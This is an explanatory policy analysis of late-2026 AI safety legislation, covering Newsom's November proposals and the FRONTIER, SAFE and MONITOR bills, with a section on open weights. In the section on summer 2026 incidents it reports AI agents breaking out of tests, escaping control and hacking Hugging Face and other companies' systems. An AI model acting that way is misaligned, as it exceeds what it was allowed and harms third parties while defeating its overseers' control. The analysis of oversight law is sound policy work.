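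### Newsom's proposals of November 2026

By September 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, Newsom was reconsidering. He ordered state agencies to prepare stronger safety measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The agencies consulted four outside experts, including the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

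The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment;
- developers report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting models down;
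- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations go further than SB 1047, which didn't give any agency the power to order a shutdown or to limit the use of AI to build better AI. Newsom criticised SB 1047 for applying strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks, whereas the new standards would cover all AI companies.

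The old objections would therefore matter again. State standards could make developers' duties clearer than "reasonable care" did, if agencies can write tests that measure danger well. Otherwise, companies will spend money on passing the tests without becoming much safer. Standards for all companies would also cover the startups that SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly left out, so a legislature would have to decide how much to require of a five-person firm. A state shutdown order would work on a hosted model but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

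California also lacks a system for checking so many models. Newsom recently signed two laws that could help create one. SB 813, which failed in 2025, now lets the state approve private organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The approval criteria are due in May 2027 and the registry starts in 2029, though Newsom has told agencies to move faster.

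SB 813 offers developers only modest legal protection in return for an assessment. If someone later sues a developer that passed, the court can consider the assessment as evidence of care, but it is not conclusive, so the developer could still lose. This protects victims more than a liability safe harbor would, but gives developers less reason to volunteer for an assessment.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to pursue the recommendations. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A new law would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect before 2028, which would give moderate opponents more power over the text.

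## The same objections to the federal bills of 2026

Several opponents of state AI safety laws said they would rather have rules from Congress. By December 2026 they had a choice of federal bills, most of which would let the government stop a release. No state law does this, so some objections that had little force against SB 53 are much stronger against the federal bills.

### Whether states are the wrong lawmakers

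A developer usually releases a model in every state at once, so the developer could have to follow fifty different sets of state rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a "growing patchwork of state AI laws" and reports the view that one national standard would be better for innovation.

Duplicate paperwork is the weaker part of this complaint. If each state law took 300 hours of work at $150 an hour, complying with all fifty would cost $2.25 million, less than half a percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The problem would be much worse if every state could block a release. Suppose fifty regulators each had a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, and decided independently. The chance of at least one rejection would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A company could withhold a chatbot from that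 state, but it couldn't keep published weights out of it.

National security is a better reason for federal testing, because a tester may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear or biological weapon is dangerous. Federal agencies hold that knowledge and state offices mostly don't, but California doesn't need it to receive incident reports.

Opponents also object that California lawmakers are in effect making rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote for them. The Constitution allows much of this, as the Supreme Court showed in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, but the political complaint is still fair. Congress can end the problem by passing its own law.

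Supporters of state laws point out that more than two years after OpenAI asked for federal rules in August 2024, Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. The states also gave Congress a model, and the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53.

### From the executive order to a federal floor

The first federal attempts to preempt state AI rules would have removed those rules without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called the ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

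President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

In the spring of 2026 the White House was still telling Congress not to create new federal rulemaking on AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that officials who had dismissed national security concerns about AI began to take them seriously in April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. Representatives Obernolte and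 Trahan mention this order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they presented their draft of the Great American AI Act.

Under their draft, developers would accept federal duties in exchange for a three-year bar on states enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this bar could cover all three state frontier laws. States could still regulate how people use AI. The federal penalties were much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that went 30 days without a required safety framework might owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

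Critics thought the states were giving up too much. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor under AI legislation into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the focus on catastrophic risk but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

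Bullock is the most useful critic because he thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but still judged that its preemption made it harmful on balance. Three years is a long time to stop states from experimenting, longer than the period from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024 to December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, narrowed the clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits, independent verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws such as negligence. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets in its summary, but these laws already existed and the clause refers to new obligations, so a court might have had to decide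 whether they survived. California could also have argued that it could still create a shutdown power like the one its agencies proposed in November, since the clause did not list shutdowns.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also pointed out that the bill lacked a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Courts often do so anyway, but they might then strike down the federal duties and keep the ban on state duties.

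None of the three main bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, California could require them within 24 hours but could not allow developers 15 days.

A federal floor doesn't resolve the complaint about fifty sets of rules, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. It would help only if states saw less need to legislate once a good national law existed. The change also removes the main thing companies stood to gain from the June bargain, which may make a law harder to pass.

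### What the FRONTIER Act required in July

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925. The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to write and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continually whether their precautions were good enough.

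This goes further than the audits in Illinois, which check only whether a company follows its own plan. It also brings back the question of how much safety is enough. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a model's expected benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the size and probability of both.

That standard could be lenient toward a very useful model. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model would pass under the bill's definition. If a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, and Learned Hand's formula would require it, but the model would pass without it. The Commerce Department could fix this through its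 minimum requirements, but the definition would still be harder to apply than reasonable care, because someone must also estimate all the model's benefits.

FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the flexible design because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the June draft, gives a franker reason for licensing private verifiers, which is that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". This concedes the strongest premise of the old objection about uncertainty. But the developer would at least get a verifier's judgment while it could still fix the model, instead of first learning a jury's view after a disaster.

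The verifiers' independence may be a bigger problem. The bill would make them prove their independence from the AI industry, and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on the market every year. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. But only about five companies would have to hire a verifier. If five verifiers shared that business equally, each would have one client and would lose all its verification income if that client left.

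The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, so the Secretary could stop a model for 135 days before needing a new finding to renew the order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

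The emergency power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The definition covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the harm to be close. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but until it decided, a developer could not be sure whether a model that might help with a pathogen next year could be subject to an order today.

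Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. A company earning $30 million a day from a model might be willing to pay that, which is presumably one reason the bill also makes wilful violations a crime. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists civil penalties for the other duties but no new right for victims to sue. Victims would keep their existing claims under state law.

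The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules. Safety frameworks and audits would become compulsory a year after enactment at the earliest. If Trump signed such a law on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until at least 1 March 2028 to comply.

Trahan's revised version keeps the licensed verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but drops the preemption of stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the December bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

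### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It gives the government the role that FRONTIER gives to private verifiers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

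SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a retailer's agent hacked into a supplier's computers, as in the earlier example, the supplier might be able to claim damages from the developer without relying on an uncertain product-liability theory. The size of this change depends on whether the supplier must prove that the developer was careless. If not, the rule is a form of strict liability, which SB 1047 avoided.

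The draft's most far-reaching provisions concern AI research. They would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources they put into frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

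Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verifiers for evaluations.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | What happens before release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private verifiers, for very large developers | Developer publishes a report; government can block in an emergency | Partly overridden |
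| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | No licence; government can block dangerous models | Remain |
| SAFE, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government tests against binding standards, and can block | Remain |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Developer needs approval | Remain |

Hashim and colleagues describe licensing, which sounds like the most drastic of these ideas, as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A developer that now waits for informal consent may have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal, so a statute with deadlines and a right to go to court could be an improvement. Such a statute would be a much larger burden on a developer that could otherwise release its model without permission.

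SAFE's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors may consider the delay necessary because CAISI would have to write standards and hire people able to evaluate frontier models. But the government would have its strongest power long before developers knew the standards it would normally judge them by.

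### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test models and report such a risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

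An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026).

Hashim objected that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A law that allows the government to block a model in one situation may imply that it can't do so in others. Similarly, the July version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This gives developers valuable protection against arbitrary orders, but it is a serious weakness to anyone who thinks the government will usually learn of a danger late. Stanciuc reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about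 Anthropic's draft, and the company agreed to revise it.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. Stan reported that it would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty is easier to meet than a duty to take reasonable care, unless the final wording also covers how well a company pursues the goal. The bill would have let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

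### If a developer wants to publish a frontier model's weights

Suppose a company already offers a frontier model through its own chatbot and now wants to publish the weights.

Under the July text of FRONTIER, the company would not need approval to release the weights. The definition of "deploy" includes giving a model to others to modify or copy, and the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new risk assessment. The company would therefore have to publish a new report when it released the weights, even though the model had not changed. This follows the principle that duties should apply while the developer still has control. Developers would also have to protect only "nonpublic" weights, so the company would not have to guard weights it had already made public.

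The company would have to consider later versions before publishing a model, because the risks of a release include what other people can foreseeably do with it. The company would not automatically be responsible for everything they did. Harm from the model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it, and victims' claims for damages would depend on ordinary state law.

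One definition in FRONTIER is unexpectedly strict about open models. Like SB 1047, the bill does not hold a developer responsible for information that people can easily find elsewhere, but it excludes only information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not use this exclusion by showing that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, gives the same answer, though it could still argue that its own release made no material difference. The clause prevents each company from using the last company's release to justify its own, but it may also stop an American developer from publishing a model that adds very little risk.

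The bill's incident rules fit open weights less well. "Loss of control" of a model is a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, and a company that publishes weights deliberately gives up control of every downloaded copy. Lawmakers surely didn't mean to count the release itself as an incident, but the Commerce Department would need to explain when someone else's copy is out of control and when the original developer has to report it.

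Under SAFE, the company would face government tests and binding standards. Hashim and colleagues describe no ban on open weights and no separate licence for them. The public warning that SAFE would end open-weight releases therefore goes beyond the draft's reported terms, but it could still prove right in practice. A standard requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model would exclude open weights without mentioning them. A standard based on dangerous abilities would still allow many open models.

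SAFE's liability rule raises a harder problem when someone modifies a developer's model. If a criminal modifies the model and orders it to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack but the developer didn't, so the developer's responsibility depends on whose intention matters. If a user who means no harm modifies the model and it hacks a hospital on its own, nobody intended the attack, but the developer can argue that the altered copy is no longer its model. Without clear answers to both questions, a company may find it safest to keep its weights private, as opponents of SB 1047 predicted.

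MONITOR would require approval to publish a model's weights if publishing them counts as a release, and the bill would make little sense if it didn't. Approval is a much bigger decision for open weights because the regulator can't undo the release. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm a month. If the model is hosted, the regulator can withdraw approval after two months, so the expected harm is $10 million. If people can download it and keep using it for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. A regulator that saw $50 million in benefits from either kind of release would approve the hosted model and refuse the open weights.

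Modified copies make licensing even harder. If every modified version of a frontier model needed its own approval, a hospital that adapted an open model to its records might have to wait for a regulator. But if modified versions were exempt, a developer could get approval for a well-protected model, and anyone could then remove its safeguards. Testing a version with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would be a sensible compromise.

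The idea of making open releases conditional on compliance is older than these bills. Biometric Update reported that a 2025 bill would have barred developers from deploying advanced models, including as open-source releases, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme.

### Which objections are stronger now

Uncertainty matters more when the government can block a release. Under SB 53, a company can tell whether it has published its framework, and a mistake costs at most $1 million per violation. Under SAFE or MONITOR, a wrong or slow government decision could keep a product off the market. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a 135-day suspension would cost $1.35 billion in revenue. The state laws avoided this danger mainly by leaving developers to judge their own models.

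Supporters have a good reply when the danger is large enough. If there were a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that caused $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, several times the revenue lost in that suspension. But this reply depends on a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and the tests for hidden objectives and rare failures are still poor. The bills are easier to justify for biological weapons and hacking, where a tester can at least observe what a model can do.

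A federal law should weaken the objection that researchers and companies would move, because they could not avoid it by leaving California for Texas. The July version of FRONTIER covered developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a laboratory in Toronto that sold to Americans would probably be covered too. Most rules discussed so far limit what a company can sell, but SAFE's limit on automated AI research would restrict the research itself, much as the stem-cell policy did. Scientists could escape that limit by working in a country without one, and the tax studies suggest that scientists from abroad would be the most likely to leave.

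A limit on the pace of research would also help less if Chinese laboratories ignored it. The bill's supporters can answer that American companies are ahead and, without a limit, would create the most dangerous systems first, but they need to estimate how long that lead would last under one.

The objection about small companies has won less support, because FRONTIER imposes its expensive duties only on the biggest spenders. Licensing would be more dangerous for a young company with only one product, because a six-month wait for approval could bankrupt it.

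### How the incidents of summer 2026 changed positions

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. The roundup also cites a Reuters report that the agent compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company.

Some of the bills that followed were already under way. Senator Mark Warner introduced his Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework to test frontier models before deployment, on the day of OpenAI's announcement. FRONTIER came two days later and grew out of the June draft, so the break-in can't explain its main features. The AI Kill Switch Act was a quicker response, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced within days of the incident. The Framework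 (2026) took the week's bills as a sign that safety mandates now had support from both parties.

The incidents had a clearer effect on what came after July. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). His committee is considering FRONTIER. Jacobs cited models breaking out of tests and hacking other companies when she presented the SAFE outline in November. Several bills now cover models that companies use only internally, which would have seemed a minor point in 2024.

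FRONTIER's reporting rules would have applied more clearly to the break-in than California's did. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, while FRONTIER's definition has no such condition. But the emergency power might not have applied. The attackers reached five customer datasets, which falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the Commerce Secretary would have had to show that the escaped agents posed a foreseeable risk of much worse harm.

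Opinion on preemption also changed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed FRONTIER in August, when the bill still limited state laws. Trahan credited the group's criticism of the earlier draft with improving the bill, according to Capitol Releases. In September, Public Knowledge signed a letter asking Congress to preserve the states' right to go further. This was compatible with its endorsement, since a group can support a bill and still want it improved. By December, Trahan had dropped the preemption of stronger state laws.

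The break-in was one of several causes. Mythos had already changed minds in the White House. Democrats also expected to win control of Congress in November, which gave them less reason to accept preemption before the new Congress began in January. Hashim and Irwin describe a fear among Democrats that Republicans would try to force through a bill of their own choosing in the lame-duck session between the election and January.

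### The complaint that the bills are too weak or too slow

Safety groups make the opposite objection, that many of these proposals are too weak. In ARI (2026), the letter that Public Knowledge signed on 16 September, more than a dozen organisations told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits, and they urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

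The December bills meet these demands to different degrees. All three leave stronger state laws alone. SAFE comes closest to meeting the demand for standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards. In July, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* had also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission is strange in a law about what happens inside companies, because employees will often know of a danger before outsiders do. SB 53 at least protects some of these employees.

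A law can also fail because nobody can carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for doing little to establish the office that would license verifiers and write the rules. Opponents of regulation should worry about this too. An office with too few experts might approve dangerous models because it can't find the problems, or delay safe ones because it can't finish its work.

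Hashim and colleagues consider the delay before it takes effect the biggest problem with SAFE. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would begin in September 2028. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so by then people could probably download models much more capable than any on sale today. But a shorter delay would rush the standards, and companies would have to comply with them before anyone knew whether they worked. Congress could reduce this conflict by starting simple duties, such as reporting incidents and preserving records, immediately and leaving the difficult standards until later.

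The White House has moved faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can cancel such a demand as quickly as he made it, and a company has less protection from an informal demand than from a statute, which it can challenge in court.

Some lawmakers think even SAFE is too permissive. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. A ban avoids having to decide how much testing is enough, but lawmakers would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to know when to stop.

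The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced MONITOR, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills under a Democratic majority, but they will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor.
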